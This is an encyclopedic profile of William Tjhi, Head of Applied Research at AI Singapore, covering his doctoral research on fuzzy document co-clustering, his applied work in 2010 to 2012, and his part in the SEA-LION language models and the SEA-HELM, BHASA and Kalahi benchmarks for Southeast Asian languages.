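# William Tjhi: career and work at AI Singapore

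## Who is William Tjhi, and how did he come to AI Singapore?

William Chandra Tjhi is a machine-learning researcher and Head of Applied Research at AI Singapore, the country's national artificial-intelligence programme. He is known mainly for SEA-LION, a family of openly released language models that the programme builds for Southeast Asian languages. Before joining AI Singapore, he earned a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), worked at a government research institute, and then worked with the state's technology agency and a travel company.

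The biographical record is thin, consisting of a handful of short speaker profiles, the names on his papers, and a job advertisement with his work address. The two most useful profiles are SCAI's *William TJHI* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, and NUS Executive Education's *William Chandra Tjhi*, an undated page from the National University of Singapore (NUS). They agree on the outline of his career, but neither gives dates for anything after his doctorate. Anyone searching for his papers will find his name written in different ways. The bibliography database dblp lists him as *William-Chandra Tjhi*, with a hyphen, while conference programmes tend to drop the middle name.

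### AI Singapore

AI Singapore is a public programme that says it launched in May 2017 to bring the country's research institutions together with start-ups and companies that develop AI products. Three public bodies drive it, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026): the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the National Research Foundation, which funds research on the government's behalf. The programme office is at the National University of Singapore (NUS). By 2026, the footer of AI Singapore web pages such as *NLP in a Great Hurry* listed two host universities, NUS and Nanyang Technological University (NTU).

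*Can't find local AI talent?*, an article by the government technology agency GovTech, covers a talk given in December 2017, seven months after AI Singapore's launch. In it, an AI Singapore manager explained that the programme would not dictate which projects the country took on, but would match companies with people who could do the work. Small firms could not pay what Google and Facebook paid, so AI Singapore set up a scheme called 100 Experiments. It also runs an apprenticeship programme for AI engineers, a doctoral fellowship and research grants. In a statement thanking AI Singapore's departing chairman, MDDI, a ministry that helps run the programme, counts more than 300 completed AI projects and close to 500 Singaporean engineers trained, but does not explain what it counts as a project.

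That chairman was Ho Teck Hua, who had led AI Singapore since 2017 and stepped down on 30 June 2026. Christian Wolfrum took over as executive chairman the next day. Wolfrum is Deputy President and Provost of NTU and was previously Vice President for Research at ETH Zurich, where he helped set up the Swiss National AI Institute and the Swiss AI Initiative. In the ministry's announcement, he said the programme's strength lay where universities and industry meet, and that "research without industry impact is incomplete". Tjhi works some way below the chairman. One senior colleague is Leslie Teo, an economist who came to data science in 2019. AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo* lists him as Senior Director of AI Products. The sources consulted do not show who Tjhi reports to.

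### Language models, benchmarks and SEA-LION

A large language model is a program that learns to produce language by predicting text. Its developers split very large amounts of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are usually billions, to make the right token more likely next time. This stage, called pre-training, leaves the model fluent in languages that are common in its training text and much weaker in those that seldom appear there.

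After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference tuning, they show it pairs of responses to the same request and train it to favour the better one.

Pre-training a model from scratch is expensive, but a team that wants one for Thai or Burmese can avoid most of the cost by training an existing model further on new text. AI Singapore makes its recent SEA-LION models this way, which is called continued pre-training. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a different model for the region, gives the amounts of text used for SEA-LION's fourth generation. One model started from Google's Gemma 3 and was trained on about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages, including English and Chinese. Another started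 from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and was trained on about 100 billion more tokens in seven languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese. The Qwen version's new text included no Khmer or Lao.

To check whether such training has worked, developers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. English benchmarks are of little help here, since a model can do well on them and still write poor Tamil. Tjhi co-authored SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's benchmark suite for Southeast Asian languages. Its abstract, on the ACL Anthology's author page *William Chandra Tjhi*, lists five areas of testing: classic language-processing tasks, abilities specific to large language models, regional linguistics, regional culture, and safety.

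SEA-LION stands for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. Tjhi is one of 31 authors on the paper that describes it, *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). He is also a named contributor to the technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (Adila, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026). The National Research Foundation funded that version through an initiative for national language models.

### Doctorate and research laboratory

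According to SCAI, Tjhi received his PhD from NTU in 2008 with a thesis on unsupervised learning, which means finding structure in data without labelled examples. The thesis, *Fuzzy and possibilistic co-clustering techniques for high-dimensional data analysis* (2008), deals with grouping documents and the words in them at the same time. Its library record also names Chen Lihui, who co-authored every paper that dblp lists for Tjhi from 2005 to 2009 and was very probably his supervisor.

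The degree was in engineering. Another catalogue entry for the same thesis, *Fuzzy and possibilistic co-clustering techniques for high-dimensional data analysis* (2019), lists it as "Doctor of Philosophy (EEE)". The abbreviation fits the address in *Dual Fuzzy-Possibilistic Coclustering for Categorization of Documents* (Tjhi and Chen, 2009), which is NTU's School of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. SCAI and the library record both give 2008 as the year he graduated, and the catalogue's 2019 date more likely reflects when the university put the thesis, or a new record of it, online. His first listed paper appeared in 2005, so the research was under way by then. The sources consulted give neither the start date of his doctoral studies nor his first degree.

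After receiving his doctorate, Tjhi "moved from basic to applied research" and worked in fields including molecular biology, according to an older author biography from the technical publisher Packt. That passage doesn't name his employer, but it was likely the Institute of High Performance Computing (IHPC). IHPC's 2012 recruitment notice, *Scientist (Data Mining/Statistical Learning)*, lists two addresses for CVs, one of which is Tjhi's at the institute.

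IHPC belongs to the Agency for Science, Technology and Research, Singapore's public research agency, which set it up in 1998 to apply large-scale computing to problems in science and industry. The vacancy was for a scientist with a PhD to join a team of computer scientists and biologists and find new ways to analyse cell images for drug discovery. Tjhi was already publishing on that subject. In *Exploratory analysis of cell-based screening data for phenotype identification in drug-siRNA study* (2011), Tjhi, Lee and colleagues used clustering to sort cells by appearance, so that biologists did not have to label the types in advance. The notice does not include his job title. He received applications, which suggests he had some part in the hiring, though he may only have been the contact for technical questions.

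Judging by his co-authors, Tjhi was probably at IHPC by 2010. That year he published with Gary Kee Khoon Lee and Terence Hung instead of Chen, on the first cell-imaging paper and a study of failures in computer clusters. Lee and Hung also co-authored the 2011 paper, and Lee co-authored a 2012 paper on expressway congestion. Tjhi was at the institute when it issued the notice, which is dated 22 February 2012 in its file name. Two more papers came out in 2013, but both return to document clustering with Chen and don't reliably show where he was working by then.

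### GovTech and Traveloka

dblp lists no papers by Tjhi from 2014 to 2022. The gap suggests that he left research for jobs where people seldom publish, and his profiles are consistent with this. SCAI describes a path through "research labs, the commercial and public sectors, to tech startups", but names no employers. Packt mentions academia, government and industry, though "government" could refer only to his time at IHPC, which is a government institute.

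Only NUS Executive Education names organisations, stating in its profile that Tjhi "has worked with leading organisations such as GovTech and Traveloka". This could mean he was an employee, a contractor or a project partner. The sources consulted give no job title, duties or dates for either organisation, and the profile may not list them in chronological order.

The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds digital systems for Singapore's public sector. Some of the work of its Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Division is close to Tjhi's doctoral subject, sorting documents by topic. GovTech advertised a public meet-up where its staff would explain how they used language processing to analyse residents' feedback on municipal problems automatically, and how a small team had quickly built a prototype to make sense of businesses' concerns. No source shows that Tjhi worked in that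 division or on either project.

The Milken Institute's *Caesar Indra*, a profile of Traveloka's president, describes the online travel company as Southeast Asia's leading travel platform. After Indra joined in 2014, its flight business grew from 10 domestic airlines to more than 200 carriers across six markets, and the company added ground transport and insurance. Tjhi's link with Traveloka may have outlasted his work there. NUS Executive Education also lists him as a part-time consultant to a start-up founded by a Traveloka co-founder, which makes a working relationship with Traveloka more likely but doesn't show when it took place.

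### When he joined AI Singapore, and his titles there

No source consulted gives the date Tjhi joined AI Singapore. The earliest firm evidence is from April 2025, when the SCAI profile placed him there and the SEA-LION paper listed him as an author. He had almost certainly joined well before then. In September 2023 he and five others published BHASA, a set of tests of how well language models handle Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Four of the five, Wei Qi Leong, Jian Gang Ngui, Yosephine Susanto and Hamsawardhini Rengarajan, also co-wrote the SEA-LION paper. Leong worked with him on another 2023 publication too, a large collection of Indonesian sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. Such work takes many months, so the collaboration may well go back to 2022 or earlier. But dblp does not record affiliations, and a shared paper is weaker evidence of employment than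 a contract or a staff page.

Sources differ slightly on his title. The SCAI profile, dated 26 April 2025, gives it as "Head of Applied Research, AI Singapore" at the top but "a Head of AI" in the text below. The programme of the Data Innovation Summit, a 2025 industry conference, lists him as "Head of Applied Research for Foundation Models". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, and large language models are the most common kind. NUS Executive Education lists him as "Head of Applied Research" and adds that he leads the development of language models for the region.

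The simplest explanation is that "Head of AI" was an earlier title, and that the conference organisers put a new heading on an old biography. The text partly supports this. It describes his machine learning practice as "more than a decade" long, which is a surprisingly low figure for April 2025, almost seventeen years after his doctorate. It also omits SEA-LION, by then the work most people would have connected with him. The article in "a Head of AI" suggests that AI Singapore had several people of that rank at the time. If this explanation is right, he changed titles before late April 2025, but the sources don't give a more precise date. The words "for Foundation Models" probably describe the scope of the same post, since both forms were in use in 2025 and nothing points to a promotion between them. The technical report of September 2026 doesn't help settle the question, because Adila and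 colleagues list its contributors alphabetically, without titles.

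## What did he research before language models?

Tjhi's doctoral research was about grouping large collections of unlabelled documents by theme. Themes overlap, so an article on drug prices belongs partly with medicine and partly with economics. A collection may contain tens of thousands of distinct words, while any one document uses only a few hundred. According to its abstract, his thesis aimed to cluster such data effectively, represent the groups in a rich and natural way, withstand outliers, and produce groups that people can interpret.

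CSAuthors, a bibliography site, lists nine papers by him from 2005 to 2009, all on this subject. The first is *Fuzzy Co-clustering of Web Documents* (2005), which he wrote with Chen Lihui. Chen worked in the Division of Information Engineering at NTU and later supervised another doctoral student, Yang Yan, on the same family of methods. Yan thanks Tjhi in the acknowledgements as a "senior graduate fellow", which makes it more likely that Chen supervised him too.

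### Grouping documents and words together

The method starts from a table with one row per document and one column per word. Each entry is usually a tf-idf weight, which is the number of times the word occurs in the document multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of documents to the number that contain the word. A word that is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere gets a high weight, and a word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero. The table ignores word order, and most of its entries are zero.

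Ordinary clustering compares whole rows, which works badly here because two documents on the same theme may share very few words. Co-clustering groups words and documents at the same time. If "road" and "jam" often occur together in other documents, a text containing only one of them can still end up near a text containing only the other. The word groups also describe the document groups.

Fuzzy co-clustering adds memberships between 0 and 1, so that the article on drug prices can belong 0.6 to one group and 0.4 to another. Yan (2013), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering Techniques for Categorization of Text Documents*, gives the formula for one such algorithm, Heuristic Fuzzy Co-clustering with Ruspini's condition (HFCR). Judging by the name, it comes from Tjhi and Chen's 2008 paper *A heuristic-based fuzzy co-clustering algorithm for categorization of high-dimensional data*. The algorithm looks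 for the memberships that maximise

$$J=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_{ri}v_{rj}d_{ij}-T_u\sum_{r=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{ri}\ln u_{ri}-T_v\sum_{r=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_{rj}\ln v_{rj}$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, *m* the number of words and *k* the number of groups, which the user chooses. The weight of word *j* in document *i* is $d_{ij}$. Document *i* has membership $u_{ri}$ in group *r*, and word *j* has membership $v_{rj}$. The first term is large when documents and the words they use heavily have high memberships in the same group. The other two terms are entropies, which are largest when memberships are spread evenly. The user also sets $T_u$ and $T_v$, and higher values make the groups fuzzier.

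There are two constraints. Each document's memberships must add up to 1 across the groups, and so must each word's:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k}u_{ri}=1\ \text{for every } i,\qquad \sum_{r=1}^{k}v_{rj}=1\ \text{for every } j$$

Two earlier algorithms, FCCM and Fuzzy CoDoK, applied this rule, known as Ruspini's condition, only to documents. For words, they required the memberships within each group to add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary. That ranks the words in a group, but makes the memberships shrink as the vocabulary grows. With 10,000 words, the average membership is 0.0001. Yan lists these unrealistically small values among the problems that HFCR's treatment of words addresses. Tjhi and Chen had been working towards this treatment since at least 2006. In *A New Fuzzy Co-clustering Algorithm for Categorization of Datasets with Overlapping Clusters* (2006), the algorithm already divides words among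 groups in the same way as documents. That year they also published *A partitioning based algorithm to fuzzy co-cluster documents and words*. In a third paper from 2006, they allowed the number of word groups to differ from the number of document groups.

### A worked example

Dividing both documents and words in this way creates a new problem, which a small table makes visible. The numbers are invented for illustration.

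| Document | road | jam | cell | drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensible split puts A and B with "road" and "jam", and C and D with "cell" and "drug". The first term of the formula is then 6 + 5 = 11, because D's use of "road" falls outside its group. Putting everything into a single group gives 12. The entropy terms are zero in both cases, so the formula as it stands scores the useless single group higher than the sensible split.

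HFCR avoids this by dividing by the size of the group. It divides each group's contribution by the sum of the group's word memberships when it updates the documents, and by the sum of its document memberships when it updates the words. In the example, the single group now scores 12/4 = 3 and the sensible split scores 6/2 + 5/2 = 5.5. Yan notes that the division also reduces the chance of numerical overflow, which is a risk for FCCM on large collections.

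Setting the derivative to zero under the constraints gives the update for a document:

$$u_{ri}=\frac{\exp\left(\dfrac{\sum_{j}v_{rj}d_{ij}}{T_u\sum_{j}v_{rj}}\right)}{\sum_{f=1}^{k}\exp\left(\dfrac{\sum_{j}v_{fj}d_{ij}}{T_u\sum_{j}v_{fj}}\right)}$$

The index *f* runs over all the groups. In words, a document's score for a group is the average weight of its words, counting each word by its membership in that group. The exponentials turn the scores into shares that add up to 1. The update for words has the same form, with documents and words swapped:

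$$v_{rj}=\frac{\exp\left(\dfrac{\sum_{i}u_{ri}d_{ij}}{T_v\sum_{i}u_{ri}}\right)}{\sum_{f=1}^{k}\exp\left(\dfrac{\sum_{i}u_{fi}d_{ij}}{T_v\sum_{i}u_{fi}}\right)}$$

Suppose the current memberships in group 1 are 0.8 for "road", 0.6 for "jam", 0.4 for "cell" and 0.2 for "drug". With two groups, the memberships in group 2 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each set adds up to 2. Let $T_u$ and $T_v$ be 0.5.

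Document D contains "road", "cell" and "drug" once each. Its score for group 1 is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.7, and for group 2 it is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.4 and 1.6, whose exponentials are about 4.06 and 4.95. D's membership in group 1 is therefore 4.06/(4.06 + 4.95), or 0.45, and its membership in group 2 is 0.55. By the same calculation, the group 1 memberships of A, B and C are 0.80, 0.73 and 0.27.

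The word update then uses these new figures. In group 1, "jam" rises from 0.60 to 0.76 and "cell" falls from 0.40 to 0.19, so one round is enough to separate two words that started as borderline. "Road" slips from 0.80 to 0.75, and "drug" rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The algorithm repeats the two updates until the document memberships almost stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. The two updates maximise slightly different quantities, so the method is a heuristic, which probably explains the name.

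### Outliers and the possibilistic variant

If a fifth document is a recipe that contains none of the four words, its score is zero for both groups, so the update gives it a membership of 0.5 in each. A document half about traffic and half about medicine would get the same memberships. The recipe also counts as half a document in each group when the algorithm updates the words, which blurs the result. This happens because a document's memberships must add up to 1. *A Mixed Co-clustering Algorithm Based on Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same weakness with two points midway between two groups, one close to them and one far away, that both get a membership of 0.5 in each group.

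Possibilistic clustering, which Krishnapuram and Keller introduced in 1993, relaxes the rule. A membership then measures how typical an item is of a group, regardless of the other groups, so the recipe could get 0.05 in both. But the result depends heavily on the starting values, and two groups sometimes turn out identical.

Tjhi and Chen responded by combining the two approaches. *Possibilistic fuzzy co-clustering of large document collections* (2007) proposes an algorithm that uses possibilistic memberships for documents, ranks the words and divides them among groups. According to the abstract, the algorithm copes with outlying documents and words and is less sensitive to its starting values. *Dual Fuzzy-Possibilistic Co-clustering for Document Categorization*, presented at a workshop in October 2007, describes a second design that keeps fuzzy and possibilistic memberships side by side.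 In the full version of 2009, Tjhi and Chen explain that they started from an existing hybrid that worked well on data with few dimensions. They turned it into a co-clustering method by adding word memberships of both kinds.

### How well the methods worked

Tjhi and Chen tested the 2009 algorithm on one artificial dataset and several standard document collections, and reported that it was effective. In *A Partitioning Based Algorithm to Fuzzy Tricluster*, Liu, Yang and Fu (2015) introduced a method for three-dimensional tables and compared it with five others, including Tjhi and Chen's robust fuzzy co-clustering (RFCC). They used data from MovieLens, a collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and reported that their method was more accurate than the earlier ones.

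That is weak evidence about RFCC, since guessing age or gender from film ratings is very different from sorting documents, and the new method had genre information. The 2017 paper by Liu, Duan and colleagues is a closer match because their algorithm also combines fuzzy and possibilistic clustering. It was more accurate and robust than RFCC and three other methods on three datasets and an artificial one. In both cases, though, the researchers were presenting their own new method.

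Fuzzy co-clustering needs less computation than most competing methods that allow overlapping groups, and it makes fewer assumptions about the data. But Yan, who built on HFCR, noted that good results depend on suitable values for $T_u$ and $T_v$, which users have to find by trial and error.

### Applied work, 2010 to 2012

After his doctorate, Tjhi moved on to practical problems, probably while he was at IHPC. CSAuthors lists nine papers from these three years, several of them written with Gary Kee Khoon Lee and Terence Hung.

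The two papers on cell images are the closest to his thesis. The first, from 2010, used clustering to identify the characteristic features of cell phenotypes with little input from the user. A phenotype here is a cell's visible form, for instance after treatment with a drug. The 2011 paper applied the same general idea to experiments that combined drugs with siRNA, short pieces of genetic material that switch off chosen genes.

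Two more papers are about failures in computer clusters, which are groups of linked machines. *Diagnosing the root-causes of failures from cluster log files* (2010) was about tracing a failure to its cause through the log files in which the machines record events. A 2011 follow-up was about explaining recurring failures.

Four papers are about analysing data in the cloud. Two of them, from 2010 and 2011, are about helping teachers manage courses, and the second also analyses how students used e-learning systems. The other two are both from 2011. One describes a system for managing the steps of a shared analysis, and the other describes a framework for large datasets, with climate data as the test case. The title of the 2012 paper with Lee, *Collaborative analytics for predicting expressway-traffic congestion*, shares the phrase "collaborative analytics" with the title of the 2011 paper on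 shared analysis, so it may describe an application of the same system.

### Semi-supervised papers and the gap after 2013

Tjhi's two 2013 papers were again about grouping documents, now with a little human guidance. Yang Yan was first author of *Fuzzy semi-supervised co-clustering for text documents*, written with Chen and Tjhi, which dblp lists in the journal *Fuzzy Sets and Systems*. Chen was also a co-author of the other paper, *Semi-supervised fuzzy co-clustering algorithm for document categorization*.

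Semi-supervised methods use a few hints in place of a full set of labels. In Yan's thesis, a hint can be the theme of a single document, or a statement that two documents do or do not belong together. For each pair that belongs together, the algorithm multiplies the two documents' memberships group by group, adds up the products and includes the total in the quantity it maximises. The total is 0.82 if both documents have memberships of 0.9 and 0.1 in the same order, but only 0.18 if one has them in the opposite order, so maximising it tends to group the pair together. For pairs that do not belong together, the algorithm subtracts the total instead. Yan added these terms to HFCR and later extended them to pairs of words, such as "computer" and "hardware", which belong together, and "soccer" and "algorithm", which do not.

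CSAuthors, like dblp, lists nothing by Tjhi between 2013 and 2023. Its list may be incomplete, since it gives his total only as "at least 33 papers" and has no title that clearly matches RFCC. Even with a few more papers, the gap would still contrast with 2005 to 2013, when he published every year.

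## What is his part in SEA-LION?

Tjhi began publishing again in 2023 as part of a team, and the SEA-LION papers list dozens of names. He heads applied research, and a reader could easily take NUS Executive Education's description of his work to mean that he leads all of SEA-LION.

That reading is too broad, given his colleagues' titles. SEA-LION comes from AI Singapore's AI Products group, whose senior director is Leslie Teo. Teo spoke for the project under that title in the Taipei Times in 2024 and still held it when Computer Weekly covered a SEA-LION developer challenge in late 2025. In the Tech For Good Institute interview *Increasing Southeast Asian Representation in AI*, Teo describes the job as leading AI Singapore's product work. Mark Pereira is Head of Partnerships in the same group. According to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language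 AI*, Pereira's team works with linguists and native speakers, and with local partners who build "offspring models" for languages that have little digital text.

"Research lead" would describe Tjhi better than "lead", though this is partly a guess, since job titles don't show which decisions are his and which are Teo's.

Shared papers give a better idea of whom he works with. Wei Qi Leong, Jian Gang Ngui, Yosephine Susanto and Hamsawardhini Rengarajan co-wrote all three papers on the test suites BHASA, Kalahi and SEA-HELM with him. Railey Montalan joined them for Kalahi and Peerat Limkonchotiwat for SEA-HELM. Raymond Ng is listed first on the 2025 SEA-LION paper but on none of the three test-suite papers, so Ng probably works mainly on the models. All seven colleagues were still on the team for version 4.8 in September 2026.

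### From its own models to adapted ones

The project began in 2023, according to a speech by a senior minister of state (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). GovInsider dates the launch to November 2022, which is probably a mistake. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* reports that the government announced a S$70 million (US$52 million) programme for language models in December 2023. The programme also pays for MERaLiON, a second model family from the Agency for Science, Technology and Research.

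AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch, on text in 11 languages. That gave the team control over the training text and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. But it was expensive, so version 2 started from Meta's Llama 3, and version 3 from Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Version 4 added Alibaba's Qwen, and by early 2026 there was also a variant built on Apertus, an open Swiss model. Version 4.8 uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

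The models also became larger than originally planned. A*STAR's *SEA LLM* set a target of 30 to 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest 4.8 model has 120 billion. Even so, Tan told the 2025 summit that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

### The version 3 recipe

Ng and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. They first gave each one 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training. They tested different mixtures of data in small trials of 10 billion tokens and settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. They included English because a model that trains only on new material tends to lose older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The continued pre-training took about six days for Llama and ten for Gemma.

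Instruction tuning followed in two rounds. The first used about 9.5 million requests and answers, mostly in English and mostly about reasoning, mathematics and code. The second used about 7.3 million, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages. Larger models from Google and Alibaba wrote those 5 million, and native speakers contributed a smaller number by hand.

Between these steps the team repeatedly merged models. Two models that descend from the same original have matching parameters, so it is possible to add up what each has learned. In the simplest form of merging,

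$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i w_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the original, $\theta_i$ those of each descendant, and $w_i$ is the weight that the developer gives it. Ng and colleagues used more elaborate variants of this idea, mainly to recover abilities that tuning had damaged.

Preference tuning raised the Llama version's score for conversation in Indonesian from 56.38 to 68.20, but its average on SEA-HELM fell from 58.01 to 51.30. A final merge with earlier versions raised the average to 61.84, while the conversation score fell to 62.65.

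Both finished models had far higher published averages than the models they started from or their instruction-tuned counterparts. The Gemma version scored 69.35, against 55.33 for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2. The gain looks smaller in the individual scores. The published average leaves out conversation, and the plain mean of the other seven scores in the same table rises only from 67.3 to 72.9. For Llama, the published gain is about 20 points, but the same calculation gives 13. The published average evidently uses a different weighting or includes tasks that have no column in the table, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on. In conversation, the Gemma version did worse than Google's model in Indonesian and Thai but better in Vietnamese.

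### Version 4.8

For version 4.8, AI Singapore adapted two Nemotron models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger one uses 12 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Its continued pre-training covered 33.5 billion tokens, far fewer than in version 3, and took about eight days on 32 NVIDIA chips.

Post-training combined ordinary instruction tuning with a method called on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer. A much larger NVIDIA model, the teacher, then works out how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in that answer. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

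$$D=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. If the student assigns 0.5 to each of two tokens and the teacher assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the two models' probabilities match. The advantage over copying a fixed set of model answers is that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes.

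On SEA-HELM, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 63.44, compared with 49.30 for the NVIDIA model it came from. The gains were very uneven:

| Language | NVIDIA base, overall | SEA-LION 4.8, overall | NVIDIA base, safety | SEA-LION 4.8, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 55.19 | 49.32 |
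| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 47.42 | 47.50 |

Burmese and Tamil account for more than 60% of the total improvement. The score for Indonesian, which the NVIDIA model already handled well, rose by 2.32 points. The 30-billion-parameter model improved less, from 46.89 to 51.57, and its Thai score fell slightly.

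The safety scores measure whether a model can recognise harmful or culturally inappropriate prompts and responses, but they don't directly measure whether the model itself behaves safely. The rise in Tamil from 0 to 65.55 may overstate the improvement. The 2025 version of SEA-HELM treats an answer in the wrong format as no answer, and if that rule still applied, part of the rise could come from the model learning to format its answers correctly. The falls in Indonesian and Filipino are harder to attribute to formatting, because the NVIDIA model was already giving usable answers in both languages.

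The developers also named two weaknesses in the training. First, they kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, which breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The model can therefore process much less Tamil at once, and each billion tokens of Tamil training data contains far less text. Khmer and Lao probably have the same problems, but SEA-HELM has no scores for either. Second, the continued pre-training data had no dedicated Filipino component. Post-training did include Filipino, and the model's overall Filipino score rose by about four points, though much of that gain may have carried over from other languages.

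### Why translated tests mislead

Tjhi's contribution is easiest to see in the tests behind all these scores. He is last author of the papers on BHASA, Kalahi and SEA-HELM, a position that often goes to the senior researcher on a project.

Machine-translating an English test is the cheapest way to test a model in Thai or Tamil, but translation errors can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Translated text also differs from what people naturally write, and a model may perform well on one and badly on the other. The questions still reflect the English-speaking world, so a model can pass the test yet do badly on questions about life in Manila or Chennai.

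Careful human translation helps, but it doesn't prevent every error. In *BHASA*, Leong, Ngui and colleagues (2023) found errors in an existing hand-translated reasoning test. In one item, "The family searched the neighborhood" had become an Indonesian sentence about a family looking for its neighbours. The item also labelled the correct answer, that the dog had run away, as the effect of the search when it was the cause.

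For BHASA, the team combined existing datasets with new ones and had native speakers translate every prompt. They also created LINDSEA, a set of grammar and meaning tests that linguists wrote from scratch with native speakers. Some items are pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model has to choose the more acceptable one. The team first tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and results were generally best in Indonesian, followed by Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil.

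BHASA grew into SEA-HELM. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri et al., 2025) describes how the team adapted an English test of following instructions. They removed requests to change capital letters, because Thai, Tamil and Burmese scripts have none, and replaced requests to use a certain letter a set number of times with requests about numbers. The test also penalises replies in the wrong language by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its replies in the right language. On the Thai test, for example, a model with 80% accuracy and 90% of its replies in Thai scores 72%.

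The suite does not fully meet its own standard. In 2025, its Tamil test of whether one sentence follows from another was still machine-translated, and several other tests were human translations from English.

### How SEA-HELM combines scores

A raw score of 50% is poor on a question with two options and fairly good on one with five. Susanto and colleagues therefore adjust each score for guessing and rescale it to run from 0 to 100. The usual formula for this is

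$$s'=100\times\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

where *s* is the raw score and *b* is what random guessing would achieve. With two options, a raw score of 75% becomes 50.

The adjusted scores for similar tasks are then averaged by ability, such as reasoning or safety. These averages are combined into a score for each language, and the language scores are combined into a regional score. For example, version 4.8's Burmese score of 31.35 is the mean of seven ability scores, which range from 10.20 for safety to 61.65 for following instructions.

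Every language counts equally in the regional score, however many people speak it, so an improvement in Burmese adds as much as the same improvement in Indonesian. This weighting suits a project meant to help neglected languages, but it makes the score a poor guide for someone who needs a model for one language, so Susanto and colleagues publish the separate results on a leaderboard.

The 2025 leaderboard used a single run of each model and gave no margins of error. For version 4.8 the team ran each model eight times and calculated 95% confidence intervals. Independence remains a concern because largely the same people built the models and SEA-HELM, the main test of them. Nine of the ten SEA-HELM authors also wrote the SEA-LION version 3 paper. The tenth, Yifan Mai, was at Stanford University, whose HELM benchmark was the basis for SEA-HELM.

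### An example from Kalahi

Kalahi tests knowledge of everyday Filipino culture. In one of its 150 questions, the user is a nine-year-old at a family reunion whose grandmother has just held out her hand. The best answer is to take the hand gently and press it to one's forehead, a gesture of respect called *mano*. One of the wrong answers is to shake her hand, which would be polite in many countries. The question is useful because a model that relies on foreign habits will probably get it wrong.

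Montalan, Ngui and colleagues (2024) began *Kalahi* with popular Google searches in the Philippines, but found that these missed much of daily life. Four native speakers then discussed further topics and wrote 84 questions, each with several good and bad answers. Seventeen other Filipinos, of different ages and incomes, criticised the drafts in focus groups. They pointed out that the best answer often depends on someone's circumstances, such as money or religion, so the team expanded the set to 150 questions.

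In the main test, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options, and adjusts for the answer's length. The model gets the point if the best answer scores higher than all the bad ones. Three Filipinos who had not worked on the questions averaged 89.1%. The best of nine models scored 46.0%, and guessing would give about 24%. SEA-LION 2.1, the team's own model, scored 40.0%, below Meta's Llama 3.1 at 44.0%. All nine were small models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

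A high score means a model answers as a typical Filipino would, which isn't always the same as giving good advice. In one question, a parent who is not rich asks what to do about an eight-year-old with severe flu. Llama 3.1 suggested taking the child to hospital. Montalan and colleagues judged this culturally irrelevant, because many families could not afford it. That may be right about what parents do, but a doctor might well prefer Llama's answer. The team acknowledges that the questions reflect life in Metro Manila more than in the rest of the country.

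### What the author lists can show

| Work | Number of names | Tjhi's position |
|---|---|---|
| BHASA (2023) | 6 | last |
| Kalahi (2024) | 7 | last |
| SEA-HELM (2025) | 10 | last |
| SEA-LION version 3 (2025) | 31 | third from last |
| SEA-LION version 4.8 (2026) | 41 | alphabetical order |

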